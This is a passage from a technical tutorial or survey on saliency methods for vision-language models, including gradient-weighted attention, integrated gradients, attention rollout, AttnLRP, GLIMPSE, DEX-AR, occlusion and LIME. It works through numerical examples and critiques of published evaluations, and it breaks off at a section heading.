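A family of models between CLIP and today's generative VLMs, including ALBEF and BLIP, combines image and text through cross-attention. The words provide the queries, and the image patches provide the keys and values. The attention matrix has a row for each word and a column for each patch, so each row can be turned into a map for its word. Everything the layer computes after this matrix has one vector per word and none per patch, so it can't be used as a feature map.

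These models often have an output for image-text matching, a logit for whether the text describes the image, and this is the usual target. In Plug-and-Play VQA, a system for answering questions about images, the score of patch $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{h=1}^{n} \sum_{j} \max\left(0, \frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha^{h}_{ji}}\right) \alpha^{h}_{ji}$$

where $\alpha^{h}_{ji}$ is the weight with which word $j$ attends to patch $i$ in head $h$, and $n$ is the number of heads. A patch scores highly if the words attend to it and if more attention to it would raise the matching score. ALBEF uses a similar procedure on the third layer of the network that combines text and image. Eight other papers in the audit explicitly adopted it, more than any other transformer version.

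People call this Grad-CAM, but it leaves out the averaging of gradients that defines the original. Suppose a head attends to two patches with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and the gradients are 1 and −1. The formula above gives the patches 0.6 and 0. Averaging the gradients first, as the original does, gives the whole head a weight of 0, so both patches get 0.

Wall and colleagues made a map for each word of the caption "A dog on a white bed" at each layer of BLIP, and the maps varied by word and layer. Middle layers gave the most localised maps, while in later layers the maps of ordinary words became diffuse or disappeared. The cause is the same as in vision transformers. When a model computes the matching score from a class token on the text side, the other words lose their influence on the score in the last layers, and their gradients approach zero. One solution is to take the gradients from the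 class token's row and multiply them by the attention of the word of interest.

### One word of a generated answer

Most current generative VLMs put visual tokens and words in a single sequence, so the procedure resembles the one for a vision transformer. To explain "Two" in the two-dogs example, we run the model on the photograph, the question and any part of the answer that precedes "Two". We store the vectors of the 256 visual tokens at a chosen layer and backpropagate from the logit of "Two" to that layer. Averaging the gradients over the 256 tokens gives one weight for each entry of the vectors. Each token's score is the weighted sum of its vector's entries, passed through a ReLU, and the scores form a 16 by 16 grid.

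Cheng and colleagues used this approach for LLaVA-1.5 on surgical images, with the logit of one generated token as the target. They modelled it on LLaVA-CAM, a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues that combines gradients with attention scores to trace how image information moves through LLaVA's layers. Cheng and colleagues say the feature map comes from the last layer of the language model but don't specify the tensor, and the choice of tensor determines whether there is a map at all. In the last layer, the visual tokens can reach the position that predicts the next word only through the attention step. The vectors that enter this step have useful gradients, but at the layer's output the gradients of the visual tokens are exactly zero, like those of the patches in a vision transformer.

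Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all locations, so each channel has the same weight everywhere in the image. Visual tokens that precede the question contain no information about it, so only these weights depend on what the user asks. If the user asks about the dog on the left and the two dogs have similar vectors, the map will highlight both, even if the model used only the left one.

*SurgXBench* also shows how hard it is to draw conclusions about a model from such maps. Cheng and colleagues compared three surgical models with CLIP, BLIP and LLaVA on frames from gallbladder operations, where annotators had drawn boxes around the instruments. They took the warmest 20% of each map and measured how much of it lay inside the box around the instrument the model named. PeskaVLP, a surgical model, recognised the hook well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections)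 of 0.74, but only 6.6% of its warmest area lay inside the hook's box. The general models mostly had better overlap but often named the wrong instrument. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the surgical models may rely on shortcuts such as the surrounding tissue.

An overlap score of 6.6% is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the hook's box. The warmest area is always 20% of the frame, so if the box fills 5% of the frame, a perfect map can score at most 25%, and a random map would score about 5% on average. Cheng and colleagues also used plain Grad-CAM for the surgical models, which have convolutional image encoders, and gradient-weighted attention for models with transformer encoders. Some of the difference between surgical and general models may therefore come from the methods.

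Occlusion gives more direct evidence. Cheng and colleagues tested one surgical model, SurgVLP, on frames where the correct description of instrument, action and target was in the model's top five. When they blacked out the warmest regions, the correct description dropped out of the top five in 28.2% of these frames. It stayed in the top five in the rest, including some where the black area completely covered the instrument. This supports the suspicion that the model can rank the correct description highly without seeing the instrument. However, the black patches may have disturbed the model in other ways, and hiding random regions of the same size would have been a useful comparison. Cheng and colleagues treat their LLaVA maps as a soft measure that doesn't fully capture the model's reasoning.

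Longer answers complicate the map further because each new word depends on the words before it. In "There are two dogs on the lawn", the map for "lawn" may still highlight the dogs, since the model predicts "lawn" from text that already includes "dogs". Li and colleagues designed Token Activation Map (TAM) in 2025 to correct this. TAM makes an activation map for each token, estimates how much of it comes from earlier tokens, subtracts that part, and then filters out isolated specks. If a patch on one of the dogs scored 0.6 for "lawn" and TAM attributed 0.5 of this to the earlier word "dogs", the patch's corrected score would be 0.1. The corrected map is easier to assign to a single word. But if the model used the dogs in the image to predict "lawn" through the earlier word, the subtraction hides that dependence on the image.

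### Giving each token its own gradient

Input times gradient leaves out the averaging across locations. It multiplies each number in a token's vector by its own gradient and adds up the products:

$$a_i = \sum_k x_{ik} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ik}}$$

Suppose the two dogs correspond to two visual tokens with the same vector, (2, 1), and the model uses only the left one. The gradient is (0.5, 0) at the left token and (0, 0) at the right one. Grad-CAM averages these to (0.25, 0) and gives both tokens a score of 0.5. Input times gradient correctly gives the left token 1.0 and the right token 0. In practice, the gradients of single tokens can be erratic, and Grad-CAM's averaging smooths them out, so its maps usually look cleaner. The literature does not always distinguish the two methods. One of the transformer versions of Grad-CAM that Wall and colleagues list multiplies features by gradients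 entry by entry and adds up the channels, which is the same calculation as input times gradient.

Neither method works where the target has levelled off, because both use the gradient at the actual photograph. Suppose the target is $f = \min(x, 1)$, where $x$ is the amount of visual evidence, and the photograph provides $x = 10$. The target is flat at that point, so the gradient and the score are both zero, even though removing the evidence would lower the target from 1 to 0.

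Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoids this by starting from the baseline $x'$ and moving to the real input $x$ in a straight line. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the total change:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + t(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i} \, dt$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first tenth of the path and 0 afterwards. Its average is 0.1, so the score is 10 × 0.1 = 1, which is the whole change in the target. In general, the scores of all the parts add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. This property is called completeness, and Grad-CAM does not have it on a transformer.

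Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the line, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. In the example, only one of eight evenly spaced points (at 1/16, 3/16 and so on) falls on the rising part of the path, so the estimated average is 1/8 and the score is 1.25, which is 25% too high. Fifty points give 1.00. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan found that between 20 and 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. Because of completeness, one can easily check the error by comparing the sum of the scores with the actual difference between the two outputs.

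The baseline matters as much as the number of steps. A part that is identical in the photograph and the baseline gets a score of zero, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. If the baseline is a black image, the pixels of a perfectly black dog all score zero, even if the answer depends on them.

*Real Images, Worse Judgments* used integrated gradients, with eight steps and a black image as the baseline, to explain how Qwen2.5-VL rates words for concreteness. People rated the word "nature" 2.92 on average on a scale from 1 to 5. With a plain white picture next to the word, the model answered 3, and the image tokens received 0.2% of the total attribution. With a photograph from Wikimedia, it answered 5, and their share rose to 9.9%.

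The study presents this as an example of a model relying more on an irrelevant picture and making a larger mistake, but the example is only one word. The target was the predicted token, so the 0.2% applies to the answer "3" and the 9.9% to the answer "5". The shares are also calculated from absolute values, so positive and negative scores add up instead of cancelling out. Completeness applies only to the signed scores, so 9.9% is not the photograph's share of the change in the logit. Using the same target in both cases, such as the logit of "5" minus the logit of "3", would show more directly whether the photograph pushed the model towards the higher rating.

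## Tracing attention through the layers with attention rollout

Unlike a Grad-CAM map, an attention map needs no backward pass. To make the simplest one for the photograph of two dogs, we pick a layer, take each head's attention row for the last position of the question, average these rows and keep the 256 entries for visual tokens. We use the last position of the question because the model predicts "Two" from there. The row for "Two" itself shows the attention used to predict the next token.

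Researchers call this raw attention. Some use only the last layer, while others average over all layers, as Kang and colleagues did for one of their baselines.

### Why the weights of one layer mislead

By layer 20, the vector at each position contains information from many other positions, so a high weight on the visual token at the left dog's head does not necessarily mean that the information came from there.

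Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how quickly attention weights stop reflecting the influence of each input word as layers are added. They trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second and −0.11 in the third, and it recovered only to 0.29 in the last.

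Attention weights also leave out the value vectors. Suppose one patch has a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1, so it contributes a vector of length 0.06. Another patch with a weight of 0.3 and a value vector of length 1 contributes five times as much, but has half the intensity on the map. If two patches have identical value vectors, shifting weight from one to the other changes the map but not the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that a model's output does not determine a unique set of attention weights.

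Averaging over heads also hides attention that only a few heads carry. If one head out of 32 puts 0.8 of its weight on a dog and the others put none there, the average is 0.025. *RECAP* (2026) studied the moments when reasoning models return to the image, and found that ten heads carried at least 53% of the attention involved, although they made up at most 4% of all heads. A simple classifier trained on the outputs of these heads to predict whether the next 20 tokens would be correct scored at least 0.66, where 0.5 is chance, compared with at most 0.55 for randomly chosen heads.

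Picking the right heads is difficult without examples to calibrate the choice. When *AnswerMap* picked heads separately for each example, the locations on the maps had almost no correlation (−0.051) with the points the model gave for the objects. The useful heads and layers also differ between models, which is one reason *Entropy-Gradient Grounding* (2026) replaces attention with the gradient of the model's uncertainty about the next token with respect to the visual tokens.

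### Multiplying the layers together

Attention rollout accounts for how information from different positions mixes across layers. It follows the attention weights from the last layer back to the input and adds up all the routes by which information from an input token could have reached a given position.

Let $W^{(l)}$ be the attention matrix of layer $l$, averaged over the heads, and let $V^{(l)}$ hold the vectors of all positions as they enter that layer. If we ignore the transformation of vectors into values, the attention step and the residual connection together give

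$$V^{(l+1)} = V^{(l)} + W^{(l)} V^{(l)} = \left(W^{(l)} + I\right) V^{(l)}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row of $W^{(l)}$ adds up to 1, so each row of $W^{(l)} + I$ adds up to 2. Halving restores the total to 1, and the rollout is the product of the resulting matrices, with the last layer on the left:

$$A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2} W^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad \tilde{A} = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

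Consider a model with two layers and three positions: patches $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the position $t$ that predicts the answer. Each position can read only itself and earlier ones. In layer 1, the averaged attention weights and their mixture with the identity are

$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

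In layer 2, the attention weights of $t$ are [0.1, 0.5, 0.4], which become [0.05, 0.25, 0.7] after mixing. The rollout for $t$ multiplies this row by the layer-1 matrix:

$$0.05\,[1, 0, 0] + 0.25\,[0.3, 0.7, 0] + 0.7\,[0.1, 0.3, 0.6] = [0.195, 0.385, 0.42]$$

The score of $p_1$ is the sum of three contributions. In layer 2, $t$ receives 0.05 directly from $p_1$ and 0.075 through $p_2$, which already contained some of $p_1$. The other 0.07 reached $t$ in layer 1. Raw attention in layer 2 gives $p_2$ five times as much weight as $p_1$, while rollout gives it only about twice as much. The remaining 0.42 stays with $t$ itself and doesn't appear on the map.

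In a generative VLM, this calculation traces attention back only to the visual tokens that enter the language model. The vision encoder has already mixed information between patches, so a full trace would also multiply the result by the encoder's rollout.

In the last layer of their model, Abnar and Zuidema found a correlation of 0.71 between rollout and the effects of replacing words, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. Rollout's advantage was smaller when they compared both with input gradients (0.54 against 0.46), and it almost disappeared on a pretrained sentiment classifier (0.13 against 0.09). All these models handled only text, and none had a causal mask, which prevents each position from attending to later ones.

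"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" also proposed attention flow, which treats each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates how much could flow from an input token to a chosen position. It did about as well as rollout in the word-replacement test (0.70) and better in the comparison with gradients (0.61). However, the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the tokens requires 16 times as much.

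Rollout ignores the value vectors, the feed-forward network in each layer and the differences between heads. It also assumes that every attention step contributes as much as the residual connection. If attention adds only a short vector to a long one, giving it half the weight greatly overstates its contribution, and the error compounds over the layers.

### The drift towards the first token

The first row of $A^{(1)}$ is [1, 0, 0] because $p_1$ has nothing before it to read. Whatever share of the rollout arrives at $p_1$ stays there, while $p_2$ loses 0.3 of its share to $p_1$ in every layer. If all the layers had the same weights as layer 1, the scores for $t$ after $L$ layers would be

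$$\left[\, 1 - 3(0.7^L) + 2(0.6^L), \;\; 3(0.7^L - 0.6^L), \;\; 0.6^L \,\right]$$

| Layers | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

In each of these layers, $t$ gives $p_2$ three times as much weight as $p_1$, yet after ten layers nearly the whole score is on $p_1$. This happens regardless of what $p_1$ contains, and it also happens with other weights as long as later positions keep giving some weight to earlier ones.

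The first token of a generative VLM is often a marker or part of a fixed instruction, so the drift toward the first token moves the score out of the image, and rescaling the heatmap's colours can hide this. If the visual tokens are in reading order, those from the top of the image are also favoured, because every later patch can attend to them. Vision encoders usually let patches attend in both directions, so they do not have this drift, but multiplying the attention matrices of many layers still tends to make the rows for different positions more alike.

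Abnar and Zuidema warned about this bias and recommended normalising for the positions each token can read, but did not test a correction. One possible correction is to divide the rollout by the result for uniform attention. In the two-layer example, uniform attention would give $t$ the scores [0.319, 0.236, 0.444]. Dividing by these gives 0.61 for $p_1$ and 1.63 for $p_2$, so $p_2$ scores higher than its position explains and $p_1$ scores lower.

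### Attention sinks

Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a lot of attention in many heads without carrying anything relevant to the question. Because the softmax makes the attention weights at each position add up to 1, a head must assign weight somewhere even when no token is useful. If that weight goes to a token with a very short value vector, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. On a heat map, however, the token may appear as a bright spot in an irrelevant part of the image, such as an empty stretch of lawn.

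*CAR* (2026) reports attention for one image in the vision encoder of InternVL3.5-8B, an open-weight VLM. The class token received 3% of the attention in layer 10, 19% in layer 12 and 36% in layer 23, while the share going to the top 1% of patches rose from 4% to 8% and then 25%. The paper studies discarding visual tokens to save computation. When it used the attention in layer 23 to decide which tokens to keep, most of the chosen tokens lay in the background, few were on the letters in the image, and the model misread the word.

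One correction is therefore to take the attention from an earlier layer, although a single image can't establish which layer is best. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that removing sinks among the visual tokens inside the language model hardly affected performance, and it proposes moving their attention to other visual tokens. For a heat map, the removal test is more useful than moving the attention, because it distinguishes a sink from a patch that gets a high weight for good reason. Deleting the brightest spots without such a test could remove the evidence for the answer.

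Rollout exaggerates the importance of attention sinks. A token that receives a high weight in many layers accumulates score along many routes, even if its value vector is short and so contributes little to each layer's output.

### Making the map depend on the answer

Plain rollout gives "Two" and "Three" the same map because its formula contains no target score. Subtracting one map from the other to explain "two rather than three" gives a blank image. Rollout scores are also never negative, so the map doesn't distinguish patches that lower the score for "Two" from patches that raise it.

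Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, bring in the target through gradients. As in the Plug-and-Play VQA formula, they multiply each attention weight by its gradient, keep only the positive products and average over the heads. They then accumulate the result over the layers:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{h=1}^{n} \max\left(0, \frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha^h} \odot \alpha^h\right), \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A} R$$

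Here $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. $R$ starts as the identity matrix, and the update runs from the first layer to the last.

In the small example, the layer-2 attention of $t$ was [0.1, 0.5, 0.4]. With one head and zero gradients in layer 1, if the layer-2 gradients for "Two" are [2, −1, 0], the patch scores are 0.2 for $p_1$ and 0 for $p_2$. If the gradients for "Three" are [−1, 1, 0], the scores are 0 and 0.5. The maps for the two answers differ even though the attention is the same. A sink also disappears from the map if its gradient is close to zero.

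This update is all that a model with a single sequence of visual tokens and words needs. In models with cross-attention, Chefer and colleagues keep separate matrices for words and patches. When the words $s$ read the patches $q$, the scores linking them change by

$$R^{sq} \leftarrow R^{sq} + \left(\bar{R}^{ss}\right)^{\top} \bar{A} \, \bar{R}^{qq}$$

The matrix $\bar{R}^{qq}$ accounts for the mixing of patches before cross-attention, and $\bar{R}^{ss}$ does the same for words. Both are normalised so that a token's own share and the share it absorbed from other tokens count equally. A further update accounts for information that passed from the words to the image patches earlier and now returns to the words.

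Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on 10,000 visual questions by removing input tokens and measuring how often the model still answered correctly. On LXMERT, an older model with cross-attention, accuracy held up well even after they had removed more than 80% of the image tokens, starting with the lowest-ranked. On an image classifier without cross-attention, the improvement over rollout was modest. When the lowest-ranked patches were removed first, the area under the accuracy curve was 54.6, compared with 53.1 for rollout (higher is better). When the highest-ranked patches were removed first, it was 17.3, compared with 20.1 for rollout (lower is better).

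The difference was largest on DETR, an object detector with cross-attention. When Chefer and colleagues turned the maps into object outlines, their method reached an average precision of 13.1, their earlier method 7.2 and rollout 0.1. These scores depend on a lenient test, in which the researchers lowered the required overlap with the true outline from 0.5 to 0.2 and left out small objects. With a stricter threshold, their method did only two to three times as well as chance.

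The rule still gives the residual connection a fixed role. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, replace it with

$$R \leftarrow \alpha R + \beta \bar{A} R, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

They estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in each layer by multiplying the vectors before and after the attention step by their gradients. If attention barely affects the target in a layer, $\beta$ is small and $R$ hardly changes. They report better results on visual questions and captions, but they tested this on a model they had built on top of CLIP.

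### Dividing the score with AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the target score and works backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each neuron in proportion to what they contributed. If $a_i$ is the value of input $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is its weight in neuron $j$, the relevance of the input is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j} + \varepsilon} \, R_j$$

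where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that keeps the denominator away from zero. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they get 6 and 2. Apart from the amounts that $\varepsilon$ and the constants in the network absorb, the total stays the same from layer to layer.

Attention complicates this because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, a weight and a value vector. The basic rule for such products, as *HiLRP* (2026) describes it, gives half of the relevance to each factor. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, follow the attention weights back through the softmax to the queries and keys. Their softmax rule multiplies each input by its gradient:

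$$R_i = x_i \left( R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j \right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the number that enters the softmax for position $i$, $s_i$ is the resulting attention weight, and $R'_i$ is the relevance of that weight. This step does not preserve the total relevance exactly. For example, if all the $x_i$ are equal, the resulting relevances add up to zero.

Other versions of LRP treat the attention weights as constants and pass relevance only through the value vectors. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains this difference, which affects how to interpret the scores. In the photograph of two dogs, the word "dogs" may determine which patches the last position reads. A version that holds the attention fixed credits those patches for the information they supplied, while AttnLRP can also credit the word for directing attention to them. Some later papers describe AttnLRP as a method that holds the softmax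 fixed, so it is worth checking the code before relying on the name. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers also left out the small networks between attention steps.

The half-and-half rule makes the scores depend on how a programmer writes the calculation. For the product $abc$, computing $(ab)c$ gives $c$ half of the relevance and $a$ a quarter, while computing $a(bc)$ swaps those shares, although the result is the same. The scores also may not match the effect of removing a token. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines this disagreement.

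In their own evaluation, Achtibat and colleagues found AttnLRP more faithful than existing methods on three language models (LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5) and on vision transformers. None of these models combines images and text. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) has since applied AttnLRP's rules to multimodal language models.

### Rules designed for generated answers

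The rule by Chefer and colleagues explains one output at a time, and they tested it on fairly shallow models. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, adapts it to long answers from deep models. GLIMPSE keeps the positive products of gradient and attention but gives more weight to heads whose attention falls where the gradients are positive. It also weights each layer by

$$\lambda_l \propto g_l \, e^{0.2\,l}$$

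where $g_l$ is the total size of the gradients in layer $l$. The exponential makes a layer count 7.4 times as much as the layer ten steps below it, if their gradients are equally large. This keeps noise from the early layers out of the map.

GLIMPSE then combines the maps of all the generated tokens. A token gets more weight if the model gave it a high probability and if it is strongly linked to the prompt. In one example, the model wrongly listed noodles among the dishes on a table. The token for "noodles" had a low weight in the combined map, mainly because its probability was low. If the model had given an invented object a high probability, the object's weight would not have been reduced in this way.

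Shen tested GLIMPSE on Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters, using a dataset in which people had marked the parts of an image they needed to answer a question. The deletion and insertion scores in the table cover the first 30% of patches removed or restored. A low deletion score means that the model's answer quickly became less likely as the top-ranked patches were removed.

| Map | Rank correlation with human maps | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
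|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues, all layers | −0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| Chefer and colleagues, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human maps | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

The first two rows show that the older rule can fail badly in a deep model. Without its depth weighting, GLIMPSE is just as fragile, and its rank correlation with the human maps falls from 0.250 to −0.167. Shen reported the settings that gave the best scores, so some of GLIMPSE's lead may come from tuning on the test. The human maps did better than GLIMPSE on deletion and insertion, even though people drew them without access to the model. An explanation based on the model's own weights and gradients should ideally do at least as well.

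*DEX-AR* adds up contributions from each layer instead of multiplying the layers together. At each layer, it applies the model's output matrix to the vector at the last position, as if the model ended there, to get an early logit for the chosen token. It then computes the gradient of this logit with respect to that layer's attention from the last position to each visual token. A head's weight is its largest gradient over the visual tokens minus its largest gradient over the text, or zero if the difference is negative. The map is the weighted sum of the gradients over all heads and layers.

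This avoids the drift towards the first token and the build-up of noise, but it counts only what the last position takes directly from the image. In the two-dogs example, information may first move from the patches to the word "dogs" and from there to the last position. DEX-AR leaves out that route, which rollout includes, and it is unclear how much this matters. *Saliency-R1* (2026) also restricts its maps to direct contributions and reports good deletion and insertion scores on Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

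The tests of DEX-AR replaced the top-ranked pixels with an average colour and measured how unlikely the correct answer became. On ImageNet photographs with BakLLaVA, DEX-AR scored 18.1 and the next best method 13.5 (higher is better). On visual questions, the advantage mostly disappeared. With LLaVA-1.5, DEX-AR and the rule by Chefer and colleagues both scored 0.93, and with PaliGemma a simpler product of attention and gradient scored 0.96 against DEX-AR's 0.95. Because the tests only measured the likelihood of the correct answer, they don't show how well the maps explain a model's mistakes.

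On LLaVA-1.5, filtering the heads made the maps more focused, raising a measure of the contrast between objects and background from 1.64 to 3.64. On PaliGemma, the paper reports that 20.4% of DEX-AR's heat fell inside the objects, compared with 27.0% of Grad-CAM's, although it also says that DEX-AR keeps its lead over the baselines on that model.

### Attention maps for charts

Charts are a demanding case because the answer often depends on a small label or on where a line ends. Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, use attention without gradients. For each token of the answer, they combine the language model's attention to the visual tokens across all heads and layers, then map the resulting scores onto the chart using the vision encoder's grid of patches. They report that a deletion test supports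 the maps.

Projecting scores onto the patch grid doesn't undo the mixing of information inside the encoder. A visual token at the top of a bar may already contain information from the axis next to it, so the model may have read the value from the axis even if the map highlights the bar. Like rollout, the method doesn't explain a particular output token, so if the model gives similar probabilities to the single tokens "40" and "45" for the height of a bar, the map is the same for both.

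An earlier study, *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025), used attention weighted by gradients, which can distinguish such answers. It tested multiplying the layers together, as rollout does, but added them instead because the sum "captured more interesting artifacts". That judgement was about how the maps looked, so it doesn't establish which version better reflects how the model processed the chart.

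## Masking image regions and fitting a linear model with LIME

Unlike Grad-CAM and attention rollout, most masking methods need only the model's outputs. They differ mainly in which regions they hide together and how they turn the recorded scores into a map.

### Hiding one region at a time

Occlusion is the simplest masking method. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the classifier predicted "tennis ball" instead. Measuring the output directly helps because the strongest feature may not be the one that most affects the classification. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature channel in the last convolutional layer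 responded to the lettering, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel.

The score of each position is the drop in the target. The user chooses the size of the square and how far it moves each time. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen moved a square of 29 by 29 pixels three pixels at a time over images of 224 by 224. This gives 66 by 66 positions, so one map takes 4,356 runs of the model. The preprint *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide. Its preferred width is 35 pixels, a compromise between sharp and smooth maps based on how they look.

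### How LIME works

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, hides many regions at once in random combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it as a way to approximate any classifier near one input with a model simple enough to read. For a photograph, it works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into superpixels, for example 50.
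2. Draw a random mask, a list of 50 ones and zeros in which 1 keeps a superpixel and 0 replaces it with a fill colour. Repeat this, for example 1,000 times.
3. Run the model on each masked photograph and record the target score.
4. Give each mask a weight, which is larger the closer the mask is to the full photograph.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the target score from the mask, using only a few of the superpixels.
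6. Colour each superpixel by its coefficient in the linear model.

A positive coefficient means that keeping the superpixel tends to raise the target, and a negative one means that it tends to lower it. If $f(z)$ is the target score under mask $z$, the linear model is $g(z) = b + \sum_i w_i z_i$, and LIME chooses its coefficients to minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z) \left( f(z) - g(z) \right)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\left( -\frac{D(z)^2}{\sigma^2} \right)$$

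The term $\Omega(g)$ limits the number of superpixels with non-zero coefficients to $K$. Finding the best $K$ superpixels exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues select them with Lasso, a type of regression with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. They then refit the coefficients of the selected superpixels without the penalty.

The kernel $\pi(z)$ converts a mask's distance $D(z)$ from the full photograph into a weight. LIME's image software uses a default kernel width $\sigma$ of 0.25 and the cosine distance, which here equals 1 minus the square root of the share of superpixels kept. A mask that keeps 90% of the superpixels gets a weight of 0.96, one that keeps half gets 0.25, and one that keeps a quarter gets 0.02. Ribeiro and colleagues described the method for images with the Euclidean distance, which grows with the number of hidden superpixels. A kernel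 width is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distance was used.

To use LIME on a VLM, we keep the question and answer fixed and change only the image. For a one-word answer, $f(z)$ can be the probability of that word. For a longer answer, teacher forcing gives the log-probability of the original answer under each mask. If an interface returns only text, $f(z)$ can be 1 when the model repeats its original answer and 0 when it doesn't.

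Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text classifiers that used at most ten words of any review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. A procedure that removed one word at a time did poorly on decision trees, because removing a single word often didn't change the prediction.

They also trained a deliberately bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 students ten of its predictions, then the same photographs with LIME maps. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Some of this change may have come from the students seeing the photographs a second time.

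LIME can find a cause only if masking a superpixel can change it. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and no set of superpixels explains the label.

### Two dogs and one answer

Suppose a user asks "Is there a dog?" about the photograph of two dogs and masks only the dogs. Either dog is enough for a "yes", so the probability of "yes" falls only when both are masked. The last column of the table shows the predictions of LIME's linear model if all four masks have equal weight.

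| Left dog | Right dog | Probability of "yes" | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.90 | 1.09 |
| Visible | Hidden | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Hidden | Visible | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 0.10 | 0.29 |

Occlusion gives the left dog a score of 0.90 − 0.87 = 0.03 and the right dog a score of 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. The map would be nearly blank, even though hiding both dogs reverses the answer.

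In the linear model, a dog's coefficient is the average probability with the dog visible minus the average with it hidden:

$$w_{\text{left}} = \frac{0.90 + 0.88}{2} - \frac{0.87 + 0.10}{2} = 0.405, \qquad w_{\text{right}} = \frac{0.90 + 0.87}{2} - \frac{0.88 + 0.10}{2} = 0.395$$

The 0.405 is the average of two effects. Hiding the left dog lowers the model's score by 0.03 when the right dog is visible and by 0.78 when the right dog is also hidden.

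Both dogs now appear on the map, but the linear model predicts a probability of 1.09 for the full photograph, which is impossible. All four predictions are off by about 0.19 because the model adds the two dogs' effects, even though the second dog adds almost nothing once the first is visible. Fitting the log-odds instead keeps the predictions below 1 but doesn't remove the errors. The model then predicts 0.96 for the full photograph and 0.23 for the one without dogs.

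Anyone who publishes a LIME map should therefore report how well the linear model fits. A common measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target scores that the linear model reproduces. Here it is 0.69. Ribeiro and colleagues recommended estimating the fit and showing it to the user, but a heat map alone does not show it.

The kernel also changes the coefficients, even with the same four measurements:

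| Kernel width (cosine distance) | Left dog | Right dog | Prediction for the full photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.03 |
| Equal weights | 0.405 | 0.395 | 1.09 |

With a width of 0.25, the mask that hides both dogs has a weight of about one ten-millionth, so it has almost no effect on the fit, which gives the same result as occlusion. The small coefficients correctly describe the effect of removing one dog from this photograph, and the large ones describe the average effect when the other dog may be missing too. SHAP sets the mask weights by a fixed rule instead of a kernel width.

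### Why LIME maps change

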